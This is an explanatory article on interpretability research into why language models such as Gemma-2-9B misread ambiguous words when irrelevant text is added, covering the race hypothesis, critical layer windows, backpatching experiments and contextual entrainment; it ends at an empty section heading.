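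A pair counts only if both answers are right, so a model that guesses yes or no at random scores 25% on average. Favoring one answer doesn't raise the score, because each pair has one yes and one no. A model that says yes with probability *p* regardless of the question gets both right with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 25%.

A model that ignored the cues could still do much better than chance. If it always took "bank" to mean a financial institution, it would get both questions right after the cue about a deposit and both wrong after the cue about fishing, and score 50%. So in the chosen condition, Gemma did no better than a model that relied entirely on default senses. But Gemma was probably using some of the cues, because blocking attention to them lowered its accuracy further.

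Lepori and colleagues looked for a condition with a score close to 50% so that later interventions could either raise or lower it. The 50% figure is therefore not an average for three distractors. It is also imprecise, with a standard error somewhere between 5 and 8 percentage points, because the 120 pairs reuse only 40 combinations of word and cue.

### Capitals, gender and other models

Two tests use the same design. In one, the cue is a statement that a country has renamed its capital, such as Egypt renaming Cairo as Beirut, and the questions ask whether the capital has the new name or the old one. In the other, the cue reveals someone's gender ("The CEO is somebody's grandmother"), and the questions ask whether that person is a man or a woman.

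The table gives the condition the researchers chose for each model. The second column shows the score a model would get from its prior alone, without using the cue.

| Test | Ignoring the cue | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word senses | 50% | 50.0%, 3 distractors | 50.8%, 5 distractors |
| Renamed capitals | 0% | 49.0%, 1 distractor | 34.8%, 1 distractor |
| Gender | 50% | 85.0%, 1 distractor | 57.9%, 5 distractors |

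Accuracy fell in all three tests and for both models as the researchers added distractors. On word senses, the smaller Gemma-2-2B scored 49.2% in the same condition as Gemma-2-9B. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy probably fell much less on gender than on word senses, since the gender result closest to 50% that the researchers could find was 85%.

Gemma failed half the capital pairs with only one distractor, even though the cue about a renamed capital names the same country as the question and so is clearly relevant. This result helps to answer an objection to the word-sense test, where the cue's relevance is less clear. In a prompt that jumps from a family name to a zoo to a semi-final, a reader could reasonably treat "I am at the zoo" as one more unrelated fragment, and then neither reading of "I see a seal" would be a misreading.

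The position of the cue also affected accuracy. With five distractors, Gemma often did best when the cue came before all of them. For ambiguous words, its accuracy sometimes followed a U-shaped curve, higher when the cue was at either end than in the middle. Llama-2 showed this curve more reliably. Other researchers had found a similar curve in prompts with thousands of tokens, but the longest prompts here had only 100 to 200.

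Lepori and colleagues designed these prompts as a stress test and don't present them as typical of real text. Few users paste random fragments between a cue and the word it explains. The models tested date from 2023 and 2024, and the instruction to answer succinctly discourages reasoning before the answer.

### Distraction in newer models

Newer studies use longer distracting text and harder questions, but none of those below tests word senses. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words before questions from four benchmarks. GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 percentage points on any benchmark.

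An average can hide changes in both directions, so the researchers had each model answer every question 20 times with the made-up words and 20 times without. If Δᵢ is the change in the share of correct answers to question *i*, their measure of instability is:

$$I = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\Delta_i|$$

If accuracy falls from 80% to 60% on one question and rises from 60% to 80% on another, the average doesn't change, but the instability is 20 points. For GPT-5.5 with reasoning off, instability was 1.4 to 4.9 points after a correction for random variation. On the worst-affected tenth of questions, its accuracy fell by 4 to 12 points, depending on the benchmark. For Mistral Large 3, the largest such fall was 53 points.

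Even ten tokens of made-up words had some effect. Having the model write out its reasoning reduced the problem but didn't remove it. On one broad multiple-choice benchmark, it cut GPT-4.1's instability from 4.3 points to 1.3.

Zhang and colleagues also had three models flag ambiguous or underspecified questions, and found that these were no more likely than others to be affected. The flags covered unclear questions in general, so this is weak evidence about homonyms. Answers tended to change more on questions that a model already answered inconsistently, though the correlation was modest (0.21) and the change could go in either direction. Irrelevant text may therefore be more likely to change a model's answer about which bank John is at if its answers already vary.

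*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) reports larger losses. Adding random documents lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's average across 11 tests from 77.8 to 70.8, and a small DeepSeek model's from 32.4 to 11.6, a 64% drop. These averages are harmonic means, which give very low scores a lot of influence. The small model's ordinary average fell by only about 25%.

Both studies tested gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, on the same set of difficult science questions and found roughly similar drops in its score. The model lost 2.9 points with random documents and 2.1 with made-up words.

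Models also did fairly well when *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested logical deduction with irrelevant rules added to the prompt. Most of the open models remained accurate with 32 of these rules, and Qwen3.5-9B made no errors with 128. DeepSeek-R1 14B's accuracy fell to 65% with 64 rules. A leading model of 2026 is therefore unlikely to fail half of Lepori and colleagues' pairs because of three stray sentences, but irrelevant text could still change its answer to a particular question.

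### How distractors can weaken a cue

Distractors can take attention away from the cue. A head's attention weights sum to one, so every token that "bank" can attend to competes with "fishing". Suppose "fishing" has a score that is higher by *g* than the scores of *n* other tokens, which are all equal. The softmax then gives it this weight:

$$\alpha = \frac{e^{g}}{e^{g} + n}$$

With 15 other tokens and a gap of 3.1, "fishing" gets a weight of 0.6. If distractors add 85 tokens, its weight falls to 0.18. In the earlier example with two numbers, the two senses of "bank" were equal at a weight of 0.4, so this drop moves "bank" from the riverside sense back to the financial one.

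A head can avoid this by giving irrelevant tokens low scores. If each distractor token scored 3 points below the other words, the 85 together would count as about four ordinary tokens, and "fishing" would keep a weight of 0.54. With 10,000 distractor tokens, keeping that weight would take a difference of about 8 points.

If "bank" attends less to the cue because of a distractor, the model's reading of the word changes. A distractor can also make the question's tokens attend less to "bank" or "fishing", and then only the answer changes. These effects can be separated by placing the distractor after "bank". The causal mask prevents "bank" from attending to later text, so any harm must arise at later tokens. Lepori and colleagues put all their distractors before the sentence with the ambiguous word, so we can't tell from their scores whether the reading changed or only the answer.

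Lee and colleagues found that models attend disproportionately to distractors, especially when they answer incorrectly. This is only a correlation, and something else, such as a difficult question, could cause both the attention to distractors and the wrong answers. The evidence that attention to distractors causes errors is stronger for Gemma, because its accuracy rose when Lepori and colleagues blocked that attention in the early layers.

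Distractors also move the cue further from the ambiguous word. Some attention heads, like one in the small Pythia model, mostly attend to the previous token. A sentence in between puts the cue out of reach of these heads, which would weaken the reading at "bank".

But distance is unlikely to be the main cause of Gemma's errors, since Gemma often did best when the cue was as far from the word as possible. This may be because a cue at the start has no distractors before it, so its hidden states can't contain information from them. A later cue's hidden states may already contain some irrelevant information when "bank" attends to them.

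### Contextual entrainment

A language model is also more likely to output a word that appears in its prompt, whether or not the word is relevant. Niu, Yuan and colleagues call this contextual entrainment in *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025). They put a sentence or a single random word before factual questions and measured how GPT-2 XL and four Llama models scored possible answers.

In all five models, even random words became more likely answers, such as "promotion" for a question about the colour of mangoes. The probability of a distracting word often rose by a factor of 10 to 100, but it usually started between 0.001% and 0.1%, so most such words remained unlikely.

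To find the attention heads responsible, the researchers gave each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B an on-off switch. They then used gradient descent to search for a small set whose removal most increased the correct answer's lead over the distracting one. The set for questions about capital cities contained 36 heads.

In one prompt, a false statement that Germany's capital is Moscow came before a question about the capital of Nigeria. "Berlin" and "Moscow" ranked second and fourth among the possible next tokens, but fell to 53rd and 68th when the 36 heads were turned off. Turning off these heads lowered accuracy in arithmetic, spelling correction and translation by at most 3 percentage points.

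Across all the test questions about capitals, distracting statements reduced the correct answer's average lead from 10.8 to 7.7 in logits, the scores before the softmax. With the heads turned off, the lead was 13.2. The correct answer still ranked first despite the distraction, and even a lead of 7.7 means odds of about 2,000 to 1 in its favour. Entrainment can therefore be easy to measure without causing errors.

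Niu and colleagues found a different set of 30 to 110 heads for each kind of fact and concluded that the heads were specific to the task. Two later studies suggest that many of the heads are shared. In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, Zheng and Shi (2026) tested 19 kinds of relation in the same model. Switching off 80 heads chosen from a mixture of relations restored 1.46 times the lead that the distractor had removed, compared with 1.40 times for 80 heads chosen for the particular relation.

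In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) found a similar effect for whole sentences. Switching off a shared set of 2% to 4% of attention heads roughly halved the effect in six models, including the Gemma-2-9B chat model that Lepori and colleagues studied. A single true statement about a different subject reduced that model's accuracy on factual questions from 81% to 74%.

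It is unclear whether entrainment is stronger or weaker in the leading models. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) compared older models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. As size increased, the boost to a random word grew from 0.82 to 1.97 logits, but the boost to the wrong answer in a false statement shrank from 9.69 to 2.30 logits. If the other scores stay the same, a boost of 0.82 logits multiplies a word's odds by about 2, and a boost of 1.97 multiplies them by about 7.

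Entrainment is a poor explanation for errors in the question-pair test because the possible answers are "yes" and "no", which random Wikipedia sentences rarely contain. Entrainment matters more for open questions. If an unrelated paragraph mentions cash and the user asks what John can see from the bank, the model is more likely to use the word "cash" in its reply.

This could change the answer without changing the reading of "bank". But the ablation experiments don't show where in the prompt the heads have their effect. Zheng and Shi, for example, switched the heads off at every token, so some of them may also change how the model represents earlier words.

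### Features borrowed from irrelevant text

The topic of an irrelevant sentence can also mislead a model, even when the model repeats none of the sentence's words. In *Stochastic Chameleons*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3 8B for the original language of *A Secret*. It answered "French", but when a statement that Honda produces the Honda Civic came before the question, it answered "Japanese". The researchers call such errors irrelevant-context hallucinations. They propose that the model identifies the kind of answer the question needs, here a language, and then combines it with a feature of the wrong subject, here Honda's country.

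Across 39 kinds of factual question, an irrelevant statement changed 38.3% of Llama-3 8B's answers, but accuracy fell only from 47.2% to 43.1%. Many of the changes must have replaced one wrong answer with another. For Mistral 7B, 48.0% of answers changed and accuracy fell from 38.2% to 35.3%.

The researchers also examined 500 answers that entered a model's top three only after they added the irrelevant statement. Of these, 71% were of the right kind and used an identifiable feature of the irrelevant subject. Llama-3 70B took its top answer from the irrelevant statement nearly as often as the 8B version did, in about 24% of cases compared with 25%.

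In Llama-3 8B, information from the irrelevant statement reached the last token mainly from layer 17 of 32 onwards, where it competed with information from the question. Cheng and colleagues took 1,000 cases in which the model had based its answer on the irrelevant statement, and blocked that statement's influence at layers 17 and 24. In 465 of them, the model switched to an answer based on the question. This is good evidence that many of these errors arise when the model puts its answer together, not when it interprets the subject of the question.

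In the John example, the equivalent would be an unrelated sentence about a mortgage. If attention heads copy the financial feature directly from "mortgage" to the question's tokens, only the model's answer changes. If the sentence comes before "bank" and a head copies the feature into "bank", the model's reading of that word changes too.

*Detecting Word Sense Disambiguation Biases in Machine Translation for Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attacks* (2020) gives examples in which a translation system mistranslated an ambiguous word after researchers added a word associated with another of its senses. The researchers chose the added words to mislead the system, whereas random Wikipedia sentences have no consistent connection to either sense of "bank". Borrowed features are therefore more likely to cause misreadings in a real document about John's finances than in Lepori and colleagues' test.

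Even an explicit denial can make a weak model more likely to give the denied answer. In *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues told GPT-2 that the Eiffel Tower is not in Chicago and then asked where it is, and the model answered "Chicago". Words related to a wrong answer also made that answer more likely, as "France" did for "French". Adding "John is not at a financial bank" to the prompt could therefore make a model like GPT-2 more likely to read "bank" in the financial sense.

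## The race hypothesis: reading a word before its sense is settled

When Gemma-2-9B misread an ambiguous word in the question-pair test, the cue was still in the prompt, and without the distractors the model had answered almost perfectly. Lepori and colleagues think that in such cases information from the cue often reaches the word too late. Some attention heads copy information from the cue into the hidden state of an ambiguous word such as "bank", while others copy information from "bank" into the hidden states of the question's tokens. If the second transfer happens before the first is complete, the question's tokens receive a version of "bank" that still contains both senses, and the model is more likely to answer wrongly.

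The race hypothesis makes two claims. The first is that the question's tokens take in information from the ambiguous word only in a limited range of layers, called the critical window, so changes to the word's representation in later layers don't affect the answer. The second is that errors occur because the word's sense is still unsettled in that window. The claims need separate evidence, because a model could have a critical window and still make all its errors for another reason, such as never having learned the sense.

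### Race conditions in software and in transformers

In programming, a race condition occurs when a result depends on which of two simultaneous operations finishes first. Suppose two programs each add 1 to a shared counter that starts at 0. If one finishes before the other starts, the counter ends at 2. If both read the 0 before either stores its result, both store 1, and one addition is lost.

Transformers differ from software with race conditions, where small differences in timing can change the result from one run to the next. A transformer's layers always run in the same order, so a given prompt produces essentially the same hidden state for "bank" at layer 10 every time. The outcome changes with the prompt, since a clear cue may settle the sense in an early layer and a cue surrounded by distractors in a later one. Because a given prompt's result is repeatable, researchers can rerun a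 failed prompt and alter one hidden state at a time, which makes these errors easier to study than most software race conditions.

Suppose, for illustration, that the question reads "bank" in layers 8 to 20 of a 42-layer model. If the sense of "bank" settles in layer 12, the question can still use it in layers 13 to 20, but a sense that settles in layer 24 comes too late for the question to use.

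Between these cases, the result varies by degree. In the earlier example with two numbers, "bank" started at 0.8 for finance and 0.2 for rivers, and three heads together moved it to 0.35 and 1.1. If this change happens in a single layer and the question's tokens attend equally to "bank" in all 13 layers of the window, the values they read average out to those in the table.

| Layer in which the sense settles | Window layers that read the settled sense | Finance | River |
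|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 13 | 0.35 | 1.10 |
| 12 | 8 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| 18 | 2 | 0.73 | 0.34 |
| 24 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

With these numbers, the river sense has more influence on the answer only if it settles by layer 14. A sense can therefore settle inside the window and still have too little influence. Real heads don't spread their attention evenly, so the cutoff in an actual model would depend on which layers of the window matter most.

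### Evidence for a critical window

Lepori and colleagues first measured how much attention the ambiguous word receives in each layer. For a word at position *s*, they added up the attention weights *A* from every later token *n* in every head *h* of layer *l*:

$$\text{attention mass}_l = \sum_{n>s}\ \sum_{h} A^{(l,h)}_{n,s}$$

In all three tests (word senses, renamed capitals and gender), Gemma-2-9B's later tokens attended more to the key word in the middle layers than in the early or late ones. This fits the idea of a window but is weak evidence for it, because an attention weight doesn't show what a head copies, and a little attention in a late layer could still carry important information.

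The next analysis used the logit lens to find out when the answer becomes visible at the last token. If *h*ₗ is that token's hidden state after layer *l*, and *w* stands for the output matrix's vector for a word, the model's preference for "yes" over "no" is:

$$g_l = w_{\text{yes}} \cdot h_l - w_{\text{no}} \cdot h_l$$

Gemma might lean towards "yes" in some layers regardless of the question. To remove this bias, the researchers compared questions that Gemma went on to answer correctly with questions that it got wrong:

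$$\Delta_l = \text{mean } g_l \text{ (right answers)} - \text{mean } g_l \text{ (wrong answers)}$$

They calculated this separately for questions whose correct answer is yes and those whose correct answer is no. For example, if *g* on the yes questions averages 1.2 at layer 10 for both right and wrong answers, the bias cancels and Δ is 0. If it averages 4 for right answers and −2 for wrong ones at layer 25, Δ is 6.

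In Gemma-2-9B, right and wrong answers were indistinguishable on this measure until around layer 20, then separated clearly in all three tests. They had to separate eventually, because the researchers had sorted the questions by Gemma's final answers, but the depth at which they separated is informative. The model has 42 layers, according to *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models* (2025), so the answer was already visible with about half the layers still to run.

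However, the logit lens may place the decision at too late a layer. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Patchscopes* that methods of this kind become much less accurate in early layers, where their results are often hard to interpret. Gemma's answer may have begun to form before layer 20 in a way that the output matrix couldn't pick up.

Both analyses only observe the model. Lepori and colleagues also intervened by blocking attention to the cue or to the distractors, five layers at a time. They set the attention weights for those tokens to zero and rescaled the other weights to sum to one. For example, if a head's attention weights are 0.3 on the cue, 0.5 on the distractors and 0.2 on everything else, blocking the distractors doubles the cue's weight to 0.6. Blocking the cue instead raises the distractors' weight to about 0.71.

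In the early layers, blocking the distractors raised Gemma's accuracy and blocking the cue lowered it. From about halfway through the network, blocking either one had no effect. Right and wrong answers separated in the logit lens at almost exactly this depth.

The blocking experiment is the strongest evidence for the window because it changes the computation and the two changes had opposite effects. If blocking attention simply damaged the model, accuracy should have fallen in both cases. But the experiment is better evidence for where the window ends than for where it begins. Blocking the cue in layer 3 could do harm because the model is moving information from "fishing" to "bank" there, even if the question's tokens don't attend to "bank" until layer 10.

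The smaller Gemma-2-2B also has a window, which ends near layer 10 of 26. That is 38% of the way through the network, compared with 48% for the larger model.

### Where the window ends in other models

Studies of other tasks have also found that a token's late hidden states matter little to the tokens after it. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped one layer of Llama 3.1 70B at a time for the first part of a text and measured how much the computation at later tokens changed. Skipping a layer in the first half of the network could change it a lot, but skipping one in the second half had hardly any effect, except for a few layers at the very top.

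These results come from only ten maths problems, but they are consistent with Ding's finding that replacing the upper-layer states of "the deer" made no difference in two smaller models.

*Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026), a study of facts and word forms, found a later cutoff. In prompts like "The capital of France is", Agarwal replaced the hidden state of "France" with that of "Japan" from a matching prompt and checked whether the model answered "Tokyo". Across four models, this changed the answer 90% to 100% of the time in early and middle layers but 2% to 4% of the time in late ones. Replacing the last token's hidden state instead worked about 2% of the time in early layers and 88% to 97% of the time in late ones. By the late layers, the information had moved from the country's name to the end of the prompt.

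The table compares the depths at which an earlier word stopped mattering. The studies measured this in different ways, so the comparison is rough.

| Model | Layers | Cutoff near layer | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 10 | 38% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 20 | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 40 | 50% |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 20–22 | 63–69% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 18–20 | 64–71% |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 24–26 | 75–81% |
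| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 32 | 89% |

A window that lasts for 89% of the model's depth leaves far more layers for a word's sense to settle than one that closes at 38%. Differences between the tasks may explain some of this gap. Agarwal's prompts are short and ask for one simple completion, whereas a model that must judge whether John can use an ATM may need its later layers for other processing.

In the study by Ma and colleagues, the layers at which Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B best separated the senses of homonyms came at least 12 layers before the cutoffs that Agarwal found. If the two sets of results can be combined, a model given a clear cue in a short sentence should settle the sense well before the cutoff. It should then misread the word by reading it too early only when something delays the sense considerably. That would fit Gemma's near-perfect score without distractors.

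Another of Agarwal's results suggests that a model may not have to read the ambiguous word immediately when answering a question. Information about the kind of answer the prompt called for, such as a capital or a language, reached the last token 10 to 16 layers before information about the country did. By analogy, a model might register that a question is about ATMs first and retrieve information about "bank" later, which would give the word's sense more layers to settle.

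### What the word's hidden state contains

The hypothesis also predicts more wrong answers when a word's sense settles late or not at all. To follow the sense through the layers, Lepori and colleagues used a Patchscope, which inserts a hidden state into a different prompt so that the model describes it in words. Ghandeharioun and colleagues, who developed the method, applied it to the last token of "Alexander the Great". The model described Great Britain when given hidden states from early layers, the Great Depression when given later ones, and Alexander only when given states from layers after those.

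For the ambiguous words, the researchers ran each prompt and saved the word's hidden state at every second layer. They then gave Gemma the prompt "Tell me about X X X" and replaced the state of each X at layer 3 with the saved one. They made Gemma begin its reply with "Sure! In this context, the word refers to" and let it continue for 15 tokens. They used PaLM 2, another Google model, to classify which sense each description matched. In one example, the description of "bow" changed from a weapon to a ribbon when the saved state came from later layers.

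The second prompt contains no cue, so the cue can affect the description only through the saved hidden state. But Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn that the layers after the insertion can add information that the hidden state did not contain. If the inserted vector is still ambiguous, Gemma may describe the default sense. A correct description of "bank" as a riverside is therefore better evidence that the context has changed the hidden state than a correct description of it as a financial institution.

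The scoring was also generous. The researchers counted a word as correctly interpreted by a given layer if the description was right at that layer or any earlier one. The score therefore cannot fall from one layer to the next, and a word that briefly took on the right sense and then lost it still counts. This inflates the scores in every condition, so comparisons between conditions remain useful.

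The correct sense appeared in later layers when the prompt contained distractors, as the race hypothesis requires. This delay doesn't depend on the model's answers, because the descriptions concern only the ambiguous word, which comes before the question.

The researchers then compared the distractor prompts that Gemma answered correctly with those it got wrong. The score was lower overall for the wrong answers, and in some of these cases no layer produced a correct description. The correct sense apparently never formed in those cases, so a longer window wouldn't have helped. A model can therefore misread a word because the cue never changes its hidden state enough, and the race hypothesis strictly applies only to the other failures.

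### Replacing the word's hidden state

When a model settles a word's sense late and also answers wrongly, both could have a common cause, such as a weak cue. To test whether the word's hidden state itself causes errors, Lepori and colleagues replaced or altered that state in four ways and checked whether Gemma's answers improved.

Cross-patching replaces a word's hidden state with one from a prompt without distractors. The researchers ran "I am holding a fishing rod. I see a bank" with its question and saved the hidden state of "bank" at a given layer, such as layer 10. They then inserted it at the same layer of the prompt with distractors. The cue, the distractors and the question stayed the same, so if the answer improved, the original hidden state of "bank" must have been at least part of the problem. This doesn't show whether the cue had reached "bank" late or had never reached it, because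 the replacement would help in either case.

Backpatching does test timing, because the replacement comes from the same prompt. The researchers saved the hidden state of "bank" from a layer in the upper half of the network, such as layer 30, then reran the prompt with that state inserted at a layer in the lower half, such as layer 6. This let the question's tokens read, during the critical window, a state that "bank" normally reaches only after the window has closed. If this corrects the answer, the model had worked out something useful about "bank" from the prompt alone, but in layers too late for the question's tokens to use it.

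The method comes from *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024), a study of questions that need two facts in a row. To complete "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is", a model must first identify John Lennon and then Yoko Ono. The researchers selected cases in which a model gave both facts correctly when prompted for each separately but failed to combine them. When they backpatched the last token of the first part ("Imagine"), at least one choice of layers gave the right answer in 32% to 66% of these cases, depending on the model.

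Their other measurements are also consistent with a race. In four of six models, the intermediate answer, such as John Lennon, became detectable at a later layer on average when the model failed than when it succeeded. In five of the six, information also reached the end of the prompt at an earlier layer when the model failed. This second comparison is less reliable because the researchers looked for any change in the output in failed cases, but for the loss of a correct answer in successful ones. A slight disturbance is more likely to change the output in some way than to make the model lose a correct answer.

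*Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) questions this step-by-step account because, in longer chains of facts, the final answer can become detectable before the intermediate answers.

Backpatching makes a word's sense available at an earlier layer, but it also gives the model extra computation, which could be why it helps. A vector from layer 30 that starts again at layer 6 passes through layers 7 to 30 a second time. In all four Llama models that Biran and colleagues tested, backpatching the last token of the whole prompt fixed slightly to moderately more failures than backpatching the end of the first part. No prompt token follows that last token, so its success is hard to attribute to information that had arrived too late for another token.

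Frozen backpatching removes this extra processing at the ambiguous word. The researchers inserted the layer-30 vector at every layer from 6 to 30, rather than only at layer 6, so neither attention nor the feed-forward blocks could change the vector for "bank". This worked about as well as ordinary backpatching. It should have failed if the late vector were useful only after a second pass through the middle layers, so the result suggests that the late vector already contained the information needed to answer the question.

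This result is somewhat surprising, since late hidden states seem to carry information mainly about the next token and the early layers never receive such a vector in normal use. It shows that the lower layers can still use the vector, whereas a failure might only have meant that the vector was in the wrong format.

The fourth change was a control, in which the researchers added random noise to the hidden state of "bank" in the lower half of the network, with a standard deviation of 1% or 5% of each number's value. If Gemma's answers were so unstable that almost any disturbance could correct them, noise should have helped too.

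### How much the answers improved

Cross-patching, backpatching and frozen backpatching all raised Gemma's accuracy in all three tests. Noise raised it only slightly. The largest improvement from backpatching was more than 30 percentage points. A gain that large was possible in the word-sense test, where Gemma started at 50%, but not in the gender test, where it started at 85%.

These gains depend on searching for a combination of layers that works for each question pair. The researchers tried every second layer in the upper half of the model as a source and every second layer in the lower half as a target, which makes about 120 combinations in a 42-layer model. They counted a pair as correct if any combination led to two right answers. No single combination, applied to every question, produced a gain of more than 30 points.

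If each of four combinations corrected a different quarter of the errors and made no right answers wrong, the search would raise the score from 50% to 100%, while any one combination would reach only 62.5%. The higher score shows how many errors at least one patch can correct, and the lower one is closer to what a user could get from a fixed setting.

The race hypothesis would predict some variation in the best layers. If distractors delay settling the word's sense until layer 22 in one prompt and layer 32 in another, a vector from layer 26 would help only in the first. But the search also makes a chance success more likely, so the noise control matters. Noise was tried more than 200 times per question pair, nearly twice as often as backpatching, and still achieved little. However, it changed the hidden state much less than a patch from a distant layer would.

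Backpatching is also not a practical repair. Lepori and colleagues acknowledge that someone would have to know in advance which word to patch and which layers to use. A chatbot that receives a long email isn't told that "bank" is the problem word, and the researchers could identify the successful layers only because they already knew the right answers. Biran and colleagues say the same about their two-fact questions, where only some choices of layers gave the correct answer.

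Lepori and colleagues also don't claim that the race hypothesis explains all of these errors. Even with the best layers for each question, backpatching left some answers wrong. The Patchscope results suggest that this is partly because the model sometimes never represents the correct sense of the word, so backpatching can't supply it.

### Longer chains and deeper models

A question about "bank" involves a short chain, in which the cue settles the word and the word informs the answer. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, argue that the same problem gets worse when a model must keep updating its picture of a situation. They write each update as:

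$$s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t)$$

If a model updates its representation of the situation with each new piece of text, and every update needs the result of the one before, each new state has to sit in a higher layer than the last. In "John walks to the bank. Mary meets him there. Her brother joins her. Can he deposit a cheque?", the place has to pass from "bank" to "there" and then on to Mary and her brother. If the sense of "bank" settles in layer 12, the brother's location may not be clear until several layers later, when the question's tokens may already have attended to the earlier text.

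Models can sometimes avoid such a chain. An attention head at the question may attend directly to "bank", or the model may combine several updates in one step. Mozer and colleagues cite proofs that for some tracking tasks the number of layers needs to grow only with the logarithm of the text's length, so doubling the text adds a fixed number of layers. They prove that a suitable transformer exists, but not that training will produce it.

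Mozer and colleagues also give a newer example of the original error, from Gemini 2.5 Flash in 2025. Fred takes a day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. The model assumed a riverbank when the user asked about footwear, but when then asked about an ATM "at this bank", it answered that Fred was very likely to find one. As in the 2024 dialogue, the model had already mentioned a riverbank, so a delay at the first "bank" can't be the whole explanation. The model sometimes answered correctly, and Mozer and colleagues say that newer and more powerful models are much less susceptible to the error.

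Extra layers alone may not account for that improvement. Csordás and colleagues compared a shallow and a deep Qwen model and found that layers matched best at the same relative depth. The deeper model seemed to spread the same kind of computation over more layers. If the timeline stretches in this way, a sense that settles in layer 24 of 42, after a window that ends at layer 20, would settle in layer 48 of 84, still after the window, which would end at layer 40. For the sense to arrive in time, it would have to settle at a smaller fraction of the depth, or the window would have to extend to a larger fraction.

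## Other explanations, and what the remedies show

Backpatching corrected many of Gemma's misreadings by moving a later hidden state of the ambiguous word into an earlier layer. The race hypothesis predicts this result, but other explanations also fit it. A search over many layers can find successes by luck, and a later hidden state may help for reasons unrelated to timing.

### Lucky successes

Suppose each attempt to repair a wrong answer has an independent chance *p* of working by luck. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts works is:

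$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 5%, at least one of twenty independent attempts will succeed 64% of the time. Lepori and colleagues tried about 120 combinations of layers on each question pair. They gained more than 30 percentage points on ambiguous words, so the search corrected over 60% of Gemma's failures. If the 120 attempts were independent, a chance of about 0.8% per attempt would be enough to correct that many by luck.

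The attempts weren't really independent, because neighbouring layers have similar hidden states. If the state from layer 28 fails, the one from layer 30 will probably fail too, so lucky successes are rarer than the formula predicts. The scoring also limits lucky successes, since a patch that only makes the model output yes more often can't get both questions right.

In the control, adding noise helped little, but the noise was very small. Noise with a standard deviation of 5% leaves a hidden state with a cosine similarity of about 0.999 to the original, whereas a vector from layer 30 replaces the whole state at layer 6. So the control doesn't rule out that some other large replacement would have worked just as well.

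Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, used a tougher control. They had Llama 3.1 8B solve school maths problems twice, once with written reasoning and once with only a final answer. Then they copied the hidden state of a single token from the written reasoning into the last prompt token of the direct-answer run. The model solved only 8.7% of the problems when answering directly, but at least one copied state led to the right answer for 99.5% of them.

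For 100 of the problems, Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced each of the roughly 65,000 copies that had worked with a random vector of the same length. Only 20.7% of the replacements gave the right answer, so the content of the copied state usually mattered. But that is about 13,500 successes, or an average of 135 per problem. Unless a few easy problems account for nearly all of them, a search with random vectors would also have solved many of the 100 problems. The researchers don't report how many problems the random vectors solved.

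Their other results suggest that some patches, including random vectors, could help by disrupting the instruction to answer directly, without supplying any of the solution. When a copied state led the model to write out full reasoning, it answered correctly 62.5% of the time, compared with 10.8% when it gave only a final answer. This possibility is less of a concern for Gemma, because Lepori and colleagues patched the ambiguous word rather than the last token of the prompt.

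Many single combinations of layers modestly improved Gemma's word-sense score when applied to every question, but putting late states into the earliest layers often lowered it. These smaller gains are better evidence than the 30-point gain that the late states contained something useful, because using the same layers for every question avoids most of the search problem.

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, tested backpatching in three models that accept both images and text. The models answered questions such as how many bananas there were, either in a picture or in a list of words, and did better with the list. The hidden states of the image tokens came to resemble those of the matching text only in later layers, after other tokens had taken information from them. The researchers used the same combination of layers for every image in a given model and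 task. Accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, about a third of the gap between images and text.

They also backpatched the text prompts to test whether extra processing alone would help, and the gains were smaller in about 79% of cases. So information can arrive too late in a transformer, and moving it earlier can help without a separate search for each question. But the average gain was far below the 30 points that Lepori and colleagues got by searching. Even this smaller gain may be slightly inflated, because the best layers were chosen for each task.

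### A stronger control

A late vector from an unrelated word would be a better test than noise. For the prompt about a fishing rod and a bank, a researcher could insert the late hidden state of "seal" from the prompt about the zoo. This vector would differ from the early layers' usual inputs about as much as the late state of "bank" does. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, likewise recommends control patches with unrelated states.

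*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) describes a control of this kind for attention heads. The researchers copied the output of certain heads from one prompt into the prompt they wanted to repair, which followed the same rule. They credited those heads with a repair only if this worked better than copying the same heads' output from a prompt of unrelated tokens, and better than copying the output of the same number of randomly chosen heads.

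In the question-pair test, however, an unrelated word would be too weak a control. If Gemma interprets the word as an animal, it should answer no to both "Is it a geographical feature?" and "Is it a financial institution?", and so fail the pair. A fairer control is the late state of "bank" from a prompt with the same distractors but no cue, because it comes from the right word and depth but contains no evidence about fishing. A late state from the prompt about a deposit should reverse the two answers.

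Even a patch that passes these tests may not work the way the model normally does. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a tiny network that sorts inputs into two classes, A and B. Ordinary A inputs activate the first or second of its three hidden units. Adding the average difference between the classes to a B input changes the network's decision to A, but only by activating the third unit, which no ordinary A input does. A vector from a late layer is similarly unlike what an early layer normally contains, and patching it in there could change Gemma's answer through a mechanism that Gemma doesn't use when it reads "bank" normally.

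### Too late, too weak or ignored

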